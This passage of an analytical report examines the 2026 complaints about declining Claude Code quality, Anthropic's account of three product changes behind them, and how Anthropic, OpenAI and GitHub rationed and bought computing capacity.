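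Another claim is that a script written to catch Claude trying to stop work early triggered 173 times in the 17 days from March 8 and never before. The programmer wrote the script in response to this behavior, so the lack of earlier triggers probably means only that the script did not exist yet.

The counts of reads and edits are more convincing. They don't depend on the encrypted signatures or on anyone's opinion of the code, and the fall is too large to dismiss as users getting used to the product and noticing more flaws, the explanation Axios raised. The counts show a change in how Claude worked on these projects, but they don't establish that Anthropic had altered the model.

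### Benchmarks that hardly moved

On April 12, the company BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6's score on its test of hallucinations, or invented facts, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks, he put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, and attributed most of the difference to a single invented answer. His 87.6% doesn't match BridgeMind's original 83.3%, so the two may have scored the tasks differently. But the scores on the shared tasks don't support a 15-point decline.

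The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Because the test compared different models, it cannot show whether either one changed over time. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in code quality based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without the tasks and the scoring method.

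Claude Code could also get worse while benchmark scores held steady. A test that sends prompts straight to the API bypasses Claude Code's default effort, its handling of old sessions and its standing instructions. Automated tests can also miss problems that programmers care about. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, and they would have rejected many that had passed an automated benchmark.

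### Anthropic's account of April 23

On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it attributed the complaints to three separate changes. These changes had also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
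| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in Claude Code's instructions | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, so they looked like one broad but erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual feedback. Neither its staff nor its internal tests reproduced the problems.

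#### Lower default effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort. The model used a lot of tokens, and for some users it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. Subscribers on the Pro version of Cowork or the desktop app could not change the effort setting, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

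Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and said it had reversed it on April 7. But according to VentureBeat, that day's change log entry covered customers using the API or outside cloud services, plus Team and Enterprise plans, and did not mention Pro or Max. Individual subscribers may therefore have waited longer, although by April 23 every user had high effort or above by default.

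#### The bug that deleted earlier thinking

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's thinking in the conversation, so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model at later steps. After an hour's pause, a session's cache has usually expired. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make resuming such sessions cheaper and faster by removing their old thinking once.

The program instead removed Claude's earlier thinking at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the thinking from the current task disappeared. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

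The bug also made sessions use more computing power. A cached token can be reused only if all the text before it stays the same, so after each deletion the chips had to process text again. Anthropic believes this caused the reports of allowances running out too fast. Earlier in April, it had mainly blamed peak-hour limits and long conversations. The bug cannot explain the first complaints, which began around March 23.

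The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

#### Word limits

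Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. When the model launched on April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. In that line, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the word limits lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

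### What the account left out

According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active between April 10 and 16, but complaints continued. Some individual subscribers may still have had the lower default, and people may have been describing earlier sessions.

The decline in February is harder to explain. Most of the fall in reads per edit and in estimated thinking in Vanik's logs had happened by the end of that month, so Anthropic's first change, on March 4, could not have caused it.

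Adaptive thinking is the most likely missing cause. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, described five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated. One user said this helped enormously, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results.

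This fits a complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who still found Claude sloppy with effort set to maximum, which a lower default cannot explain. When users blamed adaptive thinking again after the launch of Opus 4.7, Cherny rejected the criticism and said the feature performed better, according to Where's Your Ed At. The users and Cherny could both be right if the feature improves the average answer but sometimes fails badly. The April 23 account listed no fault in adaptive thinking.

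InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reported that Reddit users had found Claude Code handing work to the small Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs revealed it. A customer who had chosen Opus could therefore get some work from a weaker model even though Opus itself was unchanged. There are no published figures for how often this happened.

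### Did Anthropic alter the model?

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models and that neither the API nor the systems that run the models were affected. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints had real causes outside the models.

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model to confirm this. A good test would have sent the same large set of prompts to Opus 4.6 through the API in February and April, with identical settings and several repeats. BridgeMind's comparison was far less rigorous. The documented faults in Claude Code can explain much of what users saw after March 4, so there is little reason to assume that the model also changed. Adaptive thinking makes this less certain for February, but a model that allocates its reasoning badly can produce the same symptoms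 without having been changed after release.

### Was the aim to save computing power?

All three changes would have reduced token use if they had worked as intended, and Anthropic gave token use as one reason for lowering the default effort. The company also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to cut its own costs and that faster responses were "a convenient excuse".

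Anthropic told Axios that the lower effort setting had nothing to do with limited compute or with Mythos. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who had announced the peak-hour limits, also said the company did not degrade models to cope with demand, though both he and Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so.

The timing gives the denial some support. Anthropic began restoring high effort on April 7, when chips were still scarce, and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default later that month. It kept the peak-hour limits until May 6, when it announced the SpaceX deal. If Anthropic had needed lower effort to keep the service running, it would have had good reason to wait for new chips before raising effort again. But angry customers may have forced the decision. Also, the customers named in the April 7 change log were mostly companies and people who paid by the token.

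From March 8, thinking in Vanik's logs was shortest in the evening. The hourly medians ranged from 373 to 482 characters between 5 and 10 p.m. Pacific time, compared with 441 to 647 between 7 and 11 a.m., during Anthropic's morning peak. If Anthropic had cut thinking whenever its chips were busiest, the morning medians should have been the lowest.

benvanik nevertheless saw signs of rationing, because the longest hourly median after March 8 was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. But that extreme depends on 13 blocks from 1 a.m. Leaving out the two hours with 50 blocks or fewer brings the ratio back to 2.6. The logs therefore give no good evidence that Anthropic adjusted thinking to the load on its chips.

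Of the three, the bug is the least likely to have been a deliberate attempt to save computing power, since it made the chips process more text. The change that contained it was meant to reduce processing, but Anthropic described this as a benefit to users returning to old sessions. Less processing means both lower charges for customers and less load on Anthropic's chips, so the two motives are hard to separate.

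A similar dispute arose over how long Claude Code kept conversations in cache. One user analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls and argued that Anthropic had cut the time from an hour to five minutes in early March, and that this made long sessions use up allowances faster. Jarred Sumner, replying for Anthropic, confirmed that the company had made a change on March 6 but called it an optimization. According to VentureBeat, storing text for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the user returns to it often enough.

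The shortage could also have influenced the default effort level indirectly. Subscribers cared about token use partly because their allowances ran out, and Anthropic sets allowances partly to protect its capacity. With larger allowances, fewer people would have complained that Claude used too many tokens. Limited compute was therefore probably one reason for the lower default, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason or that Anthropic knowingly reduced quality to free up chips.

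### The reset and later findings

On April 23, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more widely, release updates more gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

Many users remained angry, especially because Anthropic had at first suggested that nothing was wrong. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the account but told LeadDev that it had come about seven weeks after the first change. Some of that delay is understandable for a bug that was hard to find, but it is harder to excuse for the lower effort setting, because Anthropic knew about that change from the start and users complained soon after.

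InfoQ also reported a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after April 20. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts may be correct.

In June, outside testers had trouble telling which model was answering them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. In this case customers could get a weaker model under the same name, but Anthropic did this to guard against misuse.

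By November, regular retesting offered a better way to detect hidden changes. AI Stupid Level (2026), a site that runs the same tests on models every day, found no sustained decline in Sonnet 4.6's coding, reasoning or tool use as of November 8. Its records for those tests went back only 25 to 46 days, so they could not show what had happened in the spring.

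## How OpenAI and GitHub rationed computing power

OpenAI and GitHub also rationed computing power, which suggests that poor planning at Anthropic was not the whole problem. In March OpenAI announced that it would close a well-known product, and its chief executive blamed a lack of computing power. In April GitHub paused sales of new individual subscriptions to its programming assistant for eight weeks.

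### The closure of Sora

Sora generated short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI launched it as an app in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On March 24 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, and no money was ever paid under the Disney deal. The app and website closed on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for the API.

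OpenAI's decision to close Sora seems to have been sudden. The company had added longer and sharper videos to the API on March 12 and a video editor to the app on March 19 (TechInformed, 2026). Teams from Disney and OpenAI reportedly learned of the closure half an hour after a meeting about a joint project (TechFinitive, *So long, Sora*).

OpenAI's leaders gave computing power as the main reason. "It's always about compute," chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said OpenAI had to concentrate its chips and staff on the next generation of models and agents, and compared the decision to one made in the GPT-3 era, when the company dropped robotics and other projects that were going well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company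 was "not even going to have enough compute" for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems.

Sora used a lot of chips. In late 2025 OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day, and the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, wrote that "our GPUs are melting". In *Beyond rate limits*, an OpenAI engineering post from February, Cohen (2026) wrote that use of both Sora and Codex, the company's coding agent, had quickly outgrown expectations. OpenAI was then still selling credits to people who reached their limits. After Sora closed, customers could spend their leftover credits on Codex.

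### How much computing power the closure freed

Sora cost OpenAI about $1 million a day, according to Wall Street Journal findings summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. The app peaked at about a million users, soon fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. If OpenAI was spending the $1 million a day to serve 500,000 users, each user cost it about $60 a month, three times the price of a Claude Pro subscription.

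However, $1 million a day is a small sum for OpenAI, whose annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was more than $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. Anthropic, which had less capacity, spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so the Sora app probably took 2% or less of OpenAI's computing power. Token use on OpenAI's API was growing by 17% to 20% a month. If the company's total need for compute grew that fast, the saving would cover three or four days of growth.

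This estimate leaves out training. OpenAI also canceled its training runs for new video models, which may have freed more chips than closing the app did, but it has published no figures.

Brockman said another reason for the choice was that Sora's models are on a "different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so improving both meant running two separate research programs. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator because it uses the GPT architecture. The generator is very popular, so OpenAI would have had good reason to cut it too if it had only wanted to save chips. OpenAI also left the Sora app running for another month and planned to keep the API open for six, which suggests that it was not desperate for Sora's chips.

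Sora also had commercial problems. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that its downloads had fallen 45% by January and that industry sources told The Verge it lagged behind competing video models. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the closure to OpenAI's planned stock market listing, because shutting Sora removed a source of copyright and safety disputes. A week earlier, applications chief Fidji Simo had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers. Legal risk explains the timing less well, because complaints about copyright and unauthorized videos of celebrities had begun soon after the app's launch.

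The Economist described OpenAI's closure of Sora as a way to move scarce computing power to more lucrative uses. This is fair but incomplete, because weak demand also made Sora easy to give up. The shortage forced OpenAI to choose between products, and with plenty of spare chips it could have kept Sora going for longer. But if Sora had been growing and making money, OpenAI would probably have cut something else.

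### Sarah Friar on shelved projects

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for computing capacity that the company could use soon. According to The Decoder's account of the interview, OpenAI was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve because it lacked the resources. It is unclear which projects she meant apart from Sora. OpenAI also reportedly paused a planned erotic version of ChatGPT and stopped trying to handle purchases inside the chatbot, but either decision may have been unrelated to chips.

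Before the spring, Friar (2026) had made a similar argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, calling compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and comparing OpenAI's capacity with its annualized revenue.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | more than $20 billion |

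She concluded that OpenAI would have grown faster with more capacity. The figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if demand had grown first and OpenAI had bought chips to meet it. She also acknowledged that OpenAI sometimes has more capacity than it needs.

In late April Friar responded to concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets. She told Bloomberg that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", but would not claim that it had met every target (*OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products*, 2026). OpenAI declined to give revenue figures. A missed target could mean that customers wanted less than OpenAI had expected, or that OpenAI lacked the chips to serve them. As a finance chief preparing for a stock market listing, Friar had an obvious reason to say that only a lack of chips was holding the company back.

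### Codex gets more generous

On April 2 OpenAI gave businesses the option of paying for Codex by the token. According to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), companies on the ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans could add Codex-only seats with no fixed fee and no rate limits. Standard Business seats still included some Codex use, and their price on an annual plan fell from $25 to $20. The Decoder listed the switch to billing by token among the signs of a shortage, but OpenAI presented it as an extra option.

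OpenAI also offered new Codex customers $100 in credits per person, up to $500 per team, although the number of Codex users on its business plans had already grown sixfold since January. The offer encouraged more use, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to reduce the load on its chips. Billing by token also allowed OpenAI to remove the rate limits for these seats.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI adjusted Plus, its cheaper plan for individuals, in April to favor many short Codex sessions spread over the week, and introduced a $100 tier for people who wanted long ones. The change to Plus had much the same purpose as Anthropic's session limit, and some customers' complaints were similar to those about Anthropic. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *CODEX LIMITS* (2026), a customer with several Business accounts wrote that in late March a five-hour allowance had lasted only a few tasks and a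 weekly allowance only half a day. OpenAI then reset the limits twice, and by April 1 the customer was satisfied. This is one customer's account, so it doesn't establish how common the problem was.

On April 8 Altman reset Codex limits again to celebrate three million weekly users and promised another reset for each additional million, up to ten million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026). Four days earlier, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers use their plans for OpenClaw.

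A reset uses computing power because it lets people who have used up their allowance start working again at once. OpenAI either had spare computing power for coding or was willing to take it from other uses. Codex is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was short of chips, but it does suggest that the company was directing chips to coding. On June 24 OpenAI stopped offering new pay-as-you-go seats to Business customers but kept existing ones. It gave no reason, so it may have been responding to heavy use or changing what it wanted to sell.

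### GitHub limits Copilot

GitHub's assistant, Copilot, at first suggested code as a programmer typed. By 2026 it could also run agents for hours across a whole project, using models from several companies, including Anthropic's Opus. Paid plans included a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could use as many as a long agent session.

On April 10 GitHub announced two kinds of limit in *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026). The first protected the service as a whole, and users who reached it had to wait until their session reset. The second applied to particular models or model families, and users who reached it could switch to another model. GitHub said heavy use and many simultaneous requests were straining its shared infrastructure, and it asked customers to spread their requests out over time.

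GitHub also removed the fast version of Opus 4.6 from its $39 Pro+ plan that day. It did not retire the model from the rest of Copilot until June 29, according to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026). Some other customers could apparently still use it during those eleven weeks.

GitHub (2026) also stopped offering free trials of the $10 Pro plan on April 10, citing a rise in abuse of the trial system. Three days later it paused the trials already under way. Abusers also use up computing power, but GitHub didn't cite a shortage, so the end of the trials shouldn't count as evidence of one.

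The larger cuts came on April 20, when GitHub (2026) stopped new sign-ups for the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, tightened usage limits and removed all Opus models from Pro. People could still join the free plan, and existing subscribers could still upgrade. On April 22 GitHub (2026) extended the halt to smaller organizations that wanted to buy Copilot Business online, although existing Business customers could still add seats.

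*Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026) noted that GitHub had published an official announcement, unlike Anthropic, which was then in trouble for quietly removing Claude Code from its Pro pricing page. GitHub also offered refunds to individual subscribers who canceled by May 20. Monthly subscribers could get back the current month's fee, and annual subscribers the value of their remaining time. The refunds did not restore access to Opus, but they were fairer than leaving subscribers to pay for a worse plan.

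### A shortage of chips or a bad price?

GitHub gave two reasons for the cuts of April 20. In its main post, it said that agents had changed how much computing power Copilot needed and that the service would get worse for everyone if GitHub did nothing, which is a problem of capacity. It also admitted that a handful of requests could now cost more than the monthly price of a plan. That problem would exist even with unlimited chips, because GitHub would still lose money on every heavy user.

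That could happen quickly with the invented agent from earlier. Suppose GitHub pays $4 per million fresh tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, leaving aside the higher price of output. A 20-step task with 48,000 fresh tokens and 532,000 cached ones would then cost about 46 cents. A 100-step run rereads far more text and would cost about $6.20, so two of them would cost more than a month of Pro.

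GitHub wrote that session limits existed mainly to prevent overload at peak times. It had added weekly limits to control long, parallel agent runs with "prohibitively high costs". Subscribers who reached the weekly limit could often keep working if they let Copilot choose the model, presumably because GitHub could then pick a cheaper or less busy one.

The halt to new sign-ups could have served either purpose. It limited additional load, and it avoided losses on people who might have paid $10 and used $100 worth of tokens. Letting existing subscribers upgrade fits the cost explanation a little better, because Pro+ brought in more money but also had more than five times the limits of Pro.

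### Copilot starts billing by the token

About a week after the halt, GitHub (2026) announced that all Copilot plans would move to billing by token on June 1. GitHub said it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of agents and could not keep doing so. It described the April measures as temporary steps to protect reliability and performance during the change, and promised to loosen usage limits once the new billing began.

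Subscription prices stayed the same, but each subscription now came with a fixed amount of "AI Credits". Pro subscribers got $10 in credits for $10 a month, and Pro+ subscribers got $39 in credits for $39 a month. GitHub deducted the price of all tokens, including cached ones, from these credits at each model's API rate. Suggestions that appeared as people typed remained free. Previously, subscribers who ran out of premium requests could keep working with a cheaper model. Now they had to buy more credits, move to a bigger plan or wait.

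At the invented prices above, $10 would cover about 21 of the 20-step tasks or one of the 100-step runs. Under the old system, a subscriber allowed 300 requests a month could have started 300 of the shorter tasks, which would cost about $137 at these prices. A light user would notice little difference.

GitHub softened the change for larger customers. From June to August, it raised monthly credits to $30 per user on the $19 Business plan and to $70 on the $39 Enterprise plan. Companies could also share unused credits among their staff. Individuals on annual plans kept the old request system until their plans expired, but from June each request to some models would use more of their allowance.

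GitHub began billing by token and introduced a larger plan called Copilot Max on June 1, but it kept new individual sign-ups closed (GitHub, 2026). After a 58-day halt, it began reopening them on June 17, in stages over about two weeks (GitHub, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

If the old prices had been the only problem, GitHub could have reopened sign-ups on June 1, because new customers would then have paid for any use beyond their credits. It waited another 16 days and reopened gradually, which suggests that it was also worried about load, though caution about the new billing system could explain the delay too. Billing by token would also have eased a shortage. GitHub probably faced both high costs and a shortage of computing power, but its posts are more specific about the costs.

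### Windsurf and Zhipu

Smaller companies had similar trouble. Windsurf, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, replaced its credit system in March with daily and weekly quotas and sold extra use at API prices, according to The Decoder. Like GitHub, Windsurf may have been responding more to the cost of heavy users than to a lack of capacity.

The strain extended beyond American companies and the weeks of Anthropic's worst outages. In February, the Chinese AI company Zhipu had more demand for its GLM-5 model than it could serve. But American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so Zhipu could have run short even if chips had been plentiful elsewhere.

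### How these cuts compare with Anthropic's

The table lists the main cuts, with Anthropic's peak-hour limits for comparison.

| Company | What it cut | Who bore it | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sora app and website | About 500,000 users | Permanent from April 26 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Sora API | Developers | Permanent, planned for September 24 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Long Codex sessions on the Plus plan | Individual subscribers | From April, no end date given | The Decoder |
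| GitHub | Fast version of Opus 4.6 | Pro+ subscribers | Permanent from April 10 | GitHub |
| GitHub | New individual subscriptions | New customers | April 20 to June 17, then a gradual reopening | GitHub |
| GitHub | Opus models on the Pro plan | Pro subscribers | From April 20, no end date given | GitHub |
| GitHub | New Business subscriptions bought online | Smaller organizations | From April 22, no end date given | GitHub |
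| Windsurf | Credits, replaced by daily and weekly quotas | Subscribers | From March, no end date given | The Decoder |
| Anthropic | Session allowances at peak hours | Free, Pro and Max users | March 26 to May 6 for Claude Code on Pro and Max | Anthropic |

Individuals with flat-rate plans bore most of the burden. Companies that paid by the token lost little, apart from developers who had built products on Sora. Agents had made flat-rate plans expensive for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub to provide, and all three began billing some heavy use by the token.

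OpenAI could close its video product without hurting its main business. Anthropic had no comparable product outside its Claude models, so it had to ration the service its customers wanted most. GitHub turned new customers away, while Anthropic kept selling subscriptions throughout the spring and asked existing customers to use less at busy hours. Anthropic's choice was better for newcomers, but each new subscriber added load to a service that was already failing often.

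OpenAI also had more computing capacity than Anthropic. In an April memo to investors, described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW, which matches Friar's figure, and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. The Anthropic figure may be too low, because it is a competitor's estimate in a document meant to make OpenAI look stronger.

Yet Anthropic wasn't obviously short of chips for its size at the end of 2025. On these figures, it had about $6.4 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt, compared with OpenAI's $10.5 billion, so it had more capacity for each dollar of sales. By April, its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion. To match OpenAI's end-of-2025 ratio, it would have needed about 2.9 GW, twice its own capacity at that time.

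Revenue is a crude measure of a company's need for computing power, especially for OpenAI, which has a very large number of free users. But the comparison suggests that Anthropic's growth in early 2026 contributed more to its shortage than the capacity it had at the start of the year.

GitHub has not published its computing capacity. Its owner, Microsoft, is one of the world's largest builders of data centers, but it also has to supply cloud customers and other AI products, so Copilot was not guaranteed enough chips.

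## Anthropic's purchases of computing capacity

In mid-April OpenAI called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep" and claimed that its rival was on "a meaningfully smaller curve", as GeekWire reported. The next week Anthropic announced its deal with Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described the deal as a signal that Anthropic would now spend heavily too. Other deals followed within weeks, but most of the capacity was due in 2027 or later.

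### Amodei's case for caution

In February, around the time the frequent outages began, Amodei explained why Anthropic was cautious about ordering data centers ahead of its revenue. He said that if he was "just off by a year in that rate of growth", or if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

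Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue this year and must order next year's computing power now. Each dollar of revenue requires 50 cents of compute, close to Anthropic's actual ratio in the second quarter of 2026, and 20 cents of other costs. Ordering enough compute for tenfold growth costs $50 billion. Ordering enough for fivefold growth costs $25 billion, but the company then has to turn away any demand beyond $50 billion of revenue. It pays for the whole order even if some of the compute goes unused.

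| Growth in demand | Profit after ordering for tenfold growth | Profit after ordering for fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Fivefold | −$10 billion | $15 billion |
| Twofold | −$34 billion | −$9 billion |

With $20 billion in the bank, the company survives any outcome if it places the smaller order, but it goes bankrupt if it places the larger one and demand only doubles. Even excluding that case, the larger order has the higher expected profit only if the chance of tenfold growth is above 62.5%.

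If demand turns out high, the cautious company can also rent more compute at short notice, provided someone has spare chips already running. If short-term compute costs 50% more, the compute needed to earn the missing $50 billion of revenue would cost $37.5 billion. Other costs would add $10 billion, leaving a profit of only $2.5 billion, but the company can keep customers who would otherwise have left.

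The table in the example counts only one year's profit, so it leaves out later losses from ordering too much or too little. Real contracts last for years, so a company that orders too much can lose money again the next year, while a company that turns customers away may lose them for good.

### Could Anthropic have seen the growth coming?

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At that rate, run-rate revenue would have risen from $9 billion at the end of the year to about $16 billion by the end of March. It reached $30 billion, so even a planner who expected another year of tenfold growth would have prepared for only about half of the sales.

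That is a good defense against the charge of incompetence. But Amodei's remark implies that Anthropic chose not to buy enough capacity for tenfold growth, because buying that much would have ruined the company if demand had grown less. The shortage was therefore partly a risk it had accepted. Anthropic's own researchers also used most of its computing power, so some of the shortage for customers came from how the company divided its capacity.

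OpenAI was right about the size of the gap. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI's point about the "curve" is weaker, because Anthropic's spending is growing faster. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows it rising from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

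OpenAI bought more computing capacity than Anthropic but still ran short, by its own account of why it closed Sora. If Anthropic had bought more, it might have had fewer outages in March, but it would have had to pay for the chips even if Claude had been less popular. In November, on the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute the company needed, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

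### What Anthropic bought

The Amazon agreement of April 20 commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity, mostly on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. It expected to get a significant number more between April and June, large numbers of the newer Trainium3 later in the year, and nearly 1 GW of capacity from the two chips by the end of December. Anthropic gave no dates for the other 4 GW.

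Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and may invest up to $20 billion more. GeekWire reported that the additional investment depends on commercial milestones, and that Amazon had made a very similar arrangement with OpenAI two months earlier, with a $50 billion investment and a $100 billion cloud deal. Amazon therefore has to build computing capacity for both companies at the same time.

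Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom is for 5 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and starts in 2027. The investment firm InterCapital lists about 3.5 GW for 2027 to 2031, so the two figures may cover different parts of the agreement. Anthropic did not publish a price in the spring. In October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the price of the TPUs from Broadcom at more than $160 billion, based on a draft of the prospectus.

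The $40 billion from Google, announced on April 24, is an investment in Anthropic and includes no computing capacity. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If that is part of the same $40 billion, only $10 billion was free of such conditions. The money can help Anthropic pay for chips, but it cannot speed up their delivery.

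In May, Anthropic also listed $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and a $50 billion investment in American data centers with Fluidstack, a company that builds them. It gave no size in gigawatts or delivery date for either.

Smaller and later deals are harder to follow because their terms are scattered across other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave and a 20-year lease of TeraWulf's data center campus in Kentucky. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* describes an agreement for AMD's MI450 chips, under which AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

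| Supplier | Size | Price when announced or reported | Chips | Delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | Over 300 megawatts | Not given | Over 220,000 from Nvidia | Within May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Over $100 billion | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Some by June 2026, nearly 1 GW by December | Anthropic |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | Not given | TPUs | From 2027 | Anthropic |
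| AMD | Up to 2 GW | Not given | MI450 | From 2027 | Vested Finance |
| TeraWulf | 0.4 GW | Not given | Not given | 2027 and 2028 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Microsoft Azure | Not given | $30 billion | Not given | Not given | Anthropic |
| Fluidstack | Not given | $50 billion | Not given | Not given | Anthropic |
| CoreWeave | Not given | $6.8 billion | Not given | Not given | Cape Fear Advisors |

### What could arrive in time

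The Amazon, Google and SpaceX agreements total more than 10 GW, about seven times the 1.4 GW that OpenAI's memo attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025. Only about 1.3 GW of the new capacity was scheduled for delivery in 2026. Amazon's first new chips may have begun to arrive in April, but Anthropic promised only that "meaningful compute" would come within three months. The agreements could not have prevented the outages of February and March because Anthropic had not yet signed them.

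Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, differed from the other purchases because it already existed and was full of working Nvidia chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had acquired it by taking over Musk's AI company xAI. Its 300 megawatts would raise Anthropic's capacity by about a fifth, or somewhat less counting whatever Anthropic had added since December. Anthropic raised usage limits the day it announced the deal.

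*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could spare such a large site partly because of technical problems. Its engineers had tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away to train Grok, xAI's model, but delays on the connection, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations hampered the effort.

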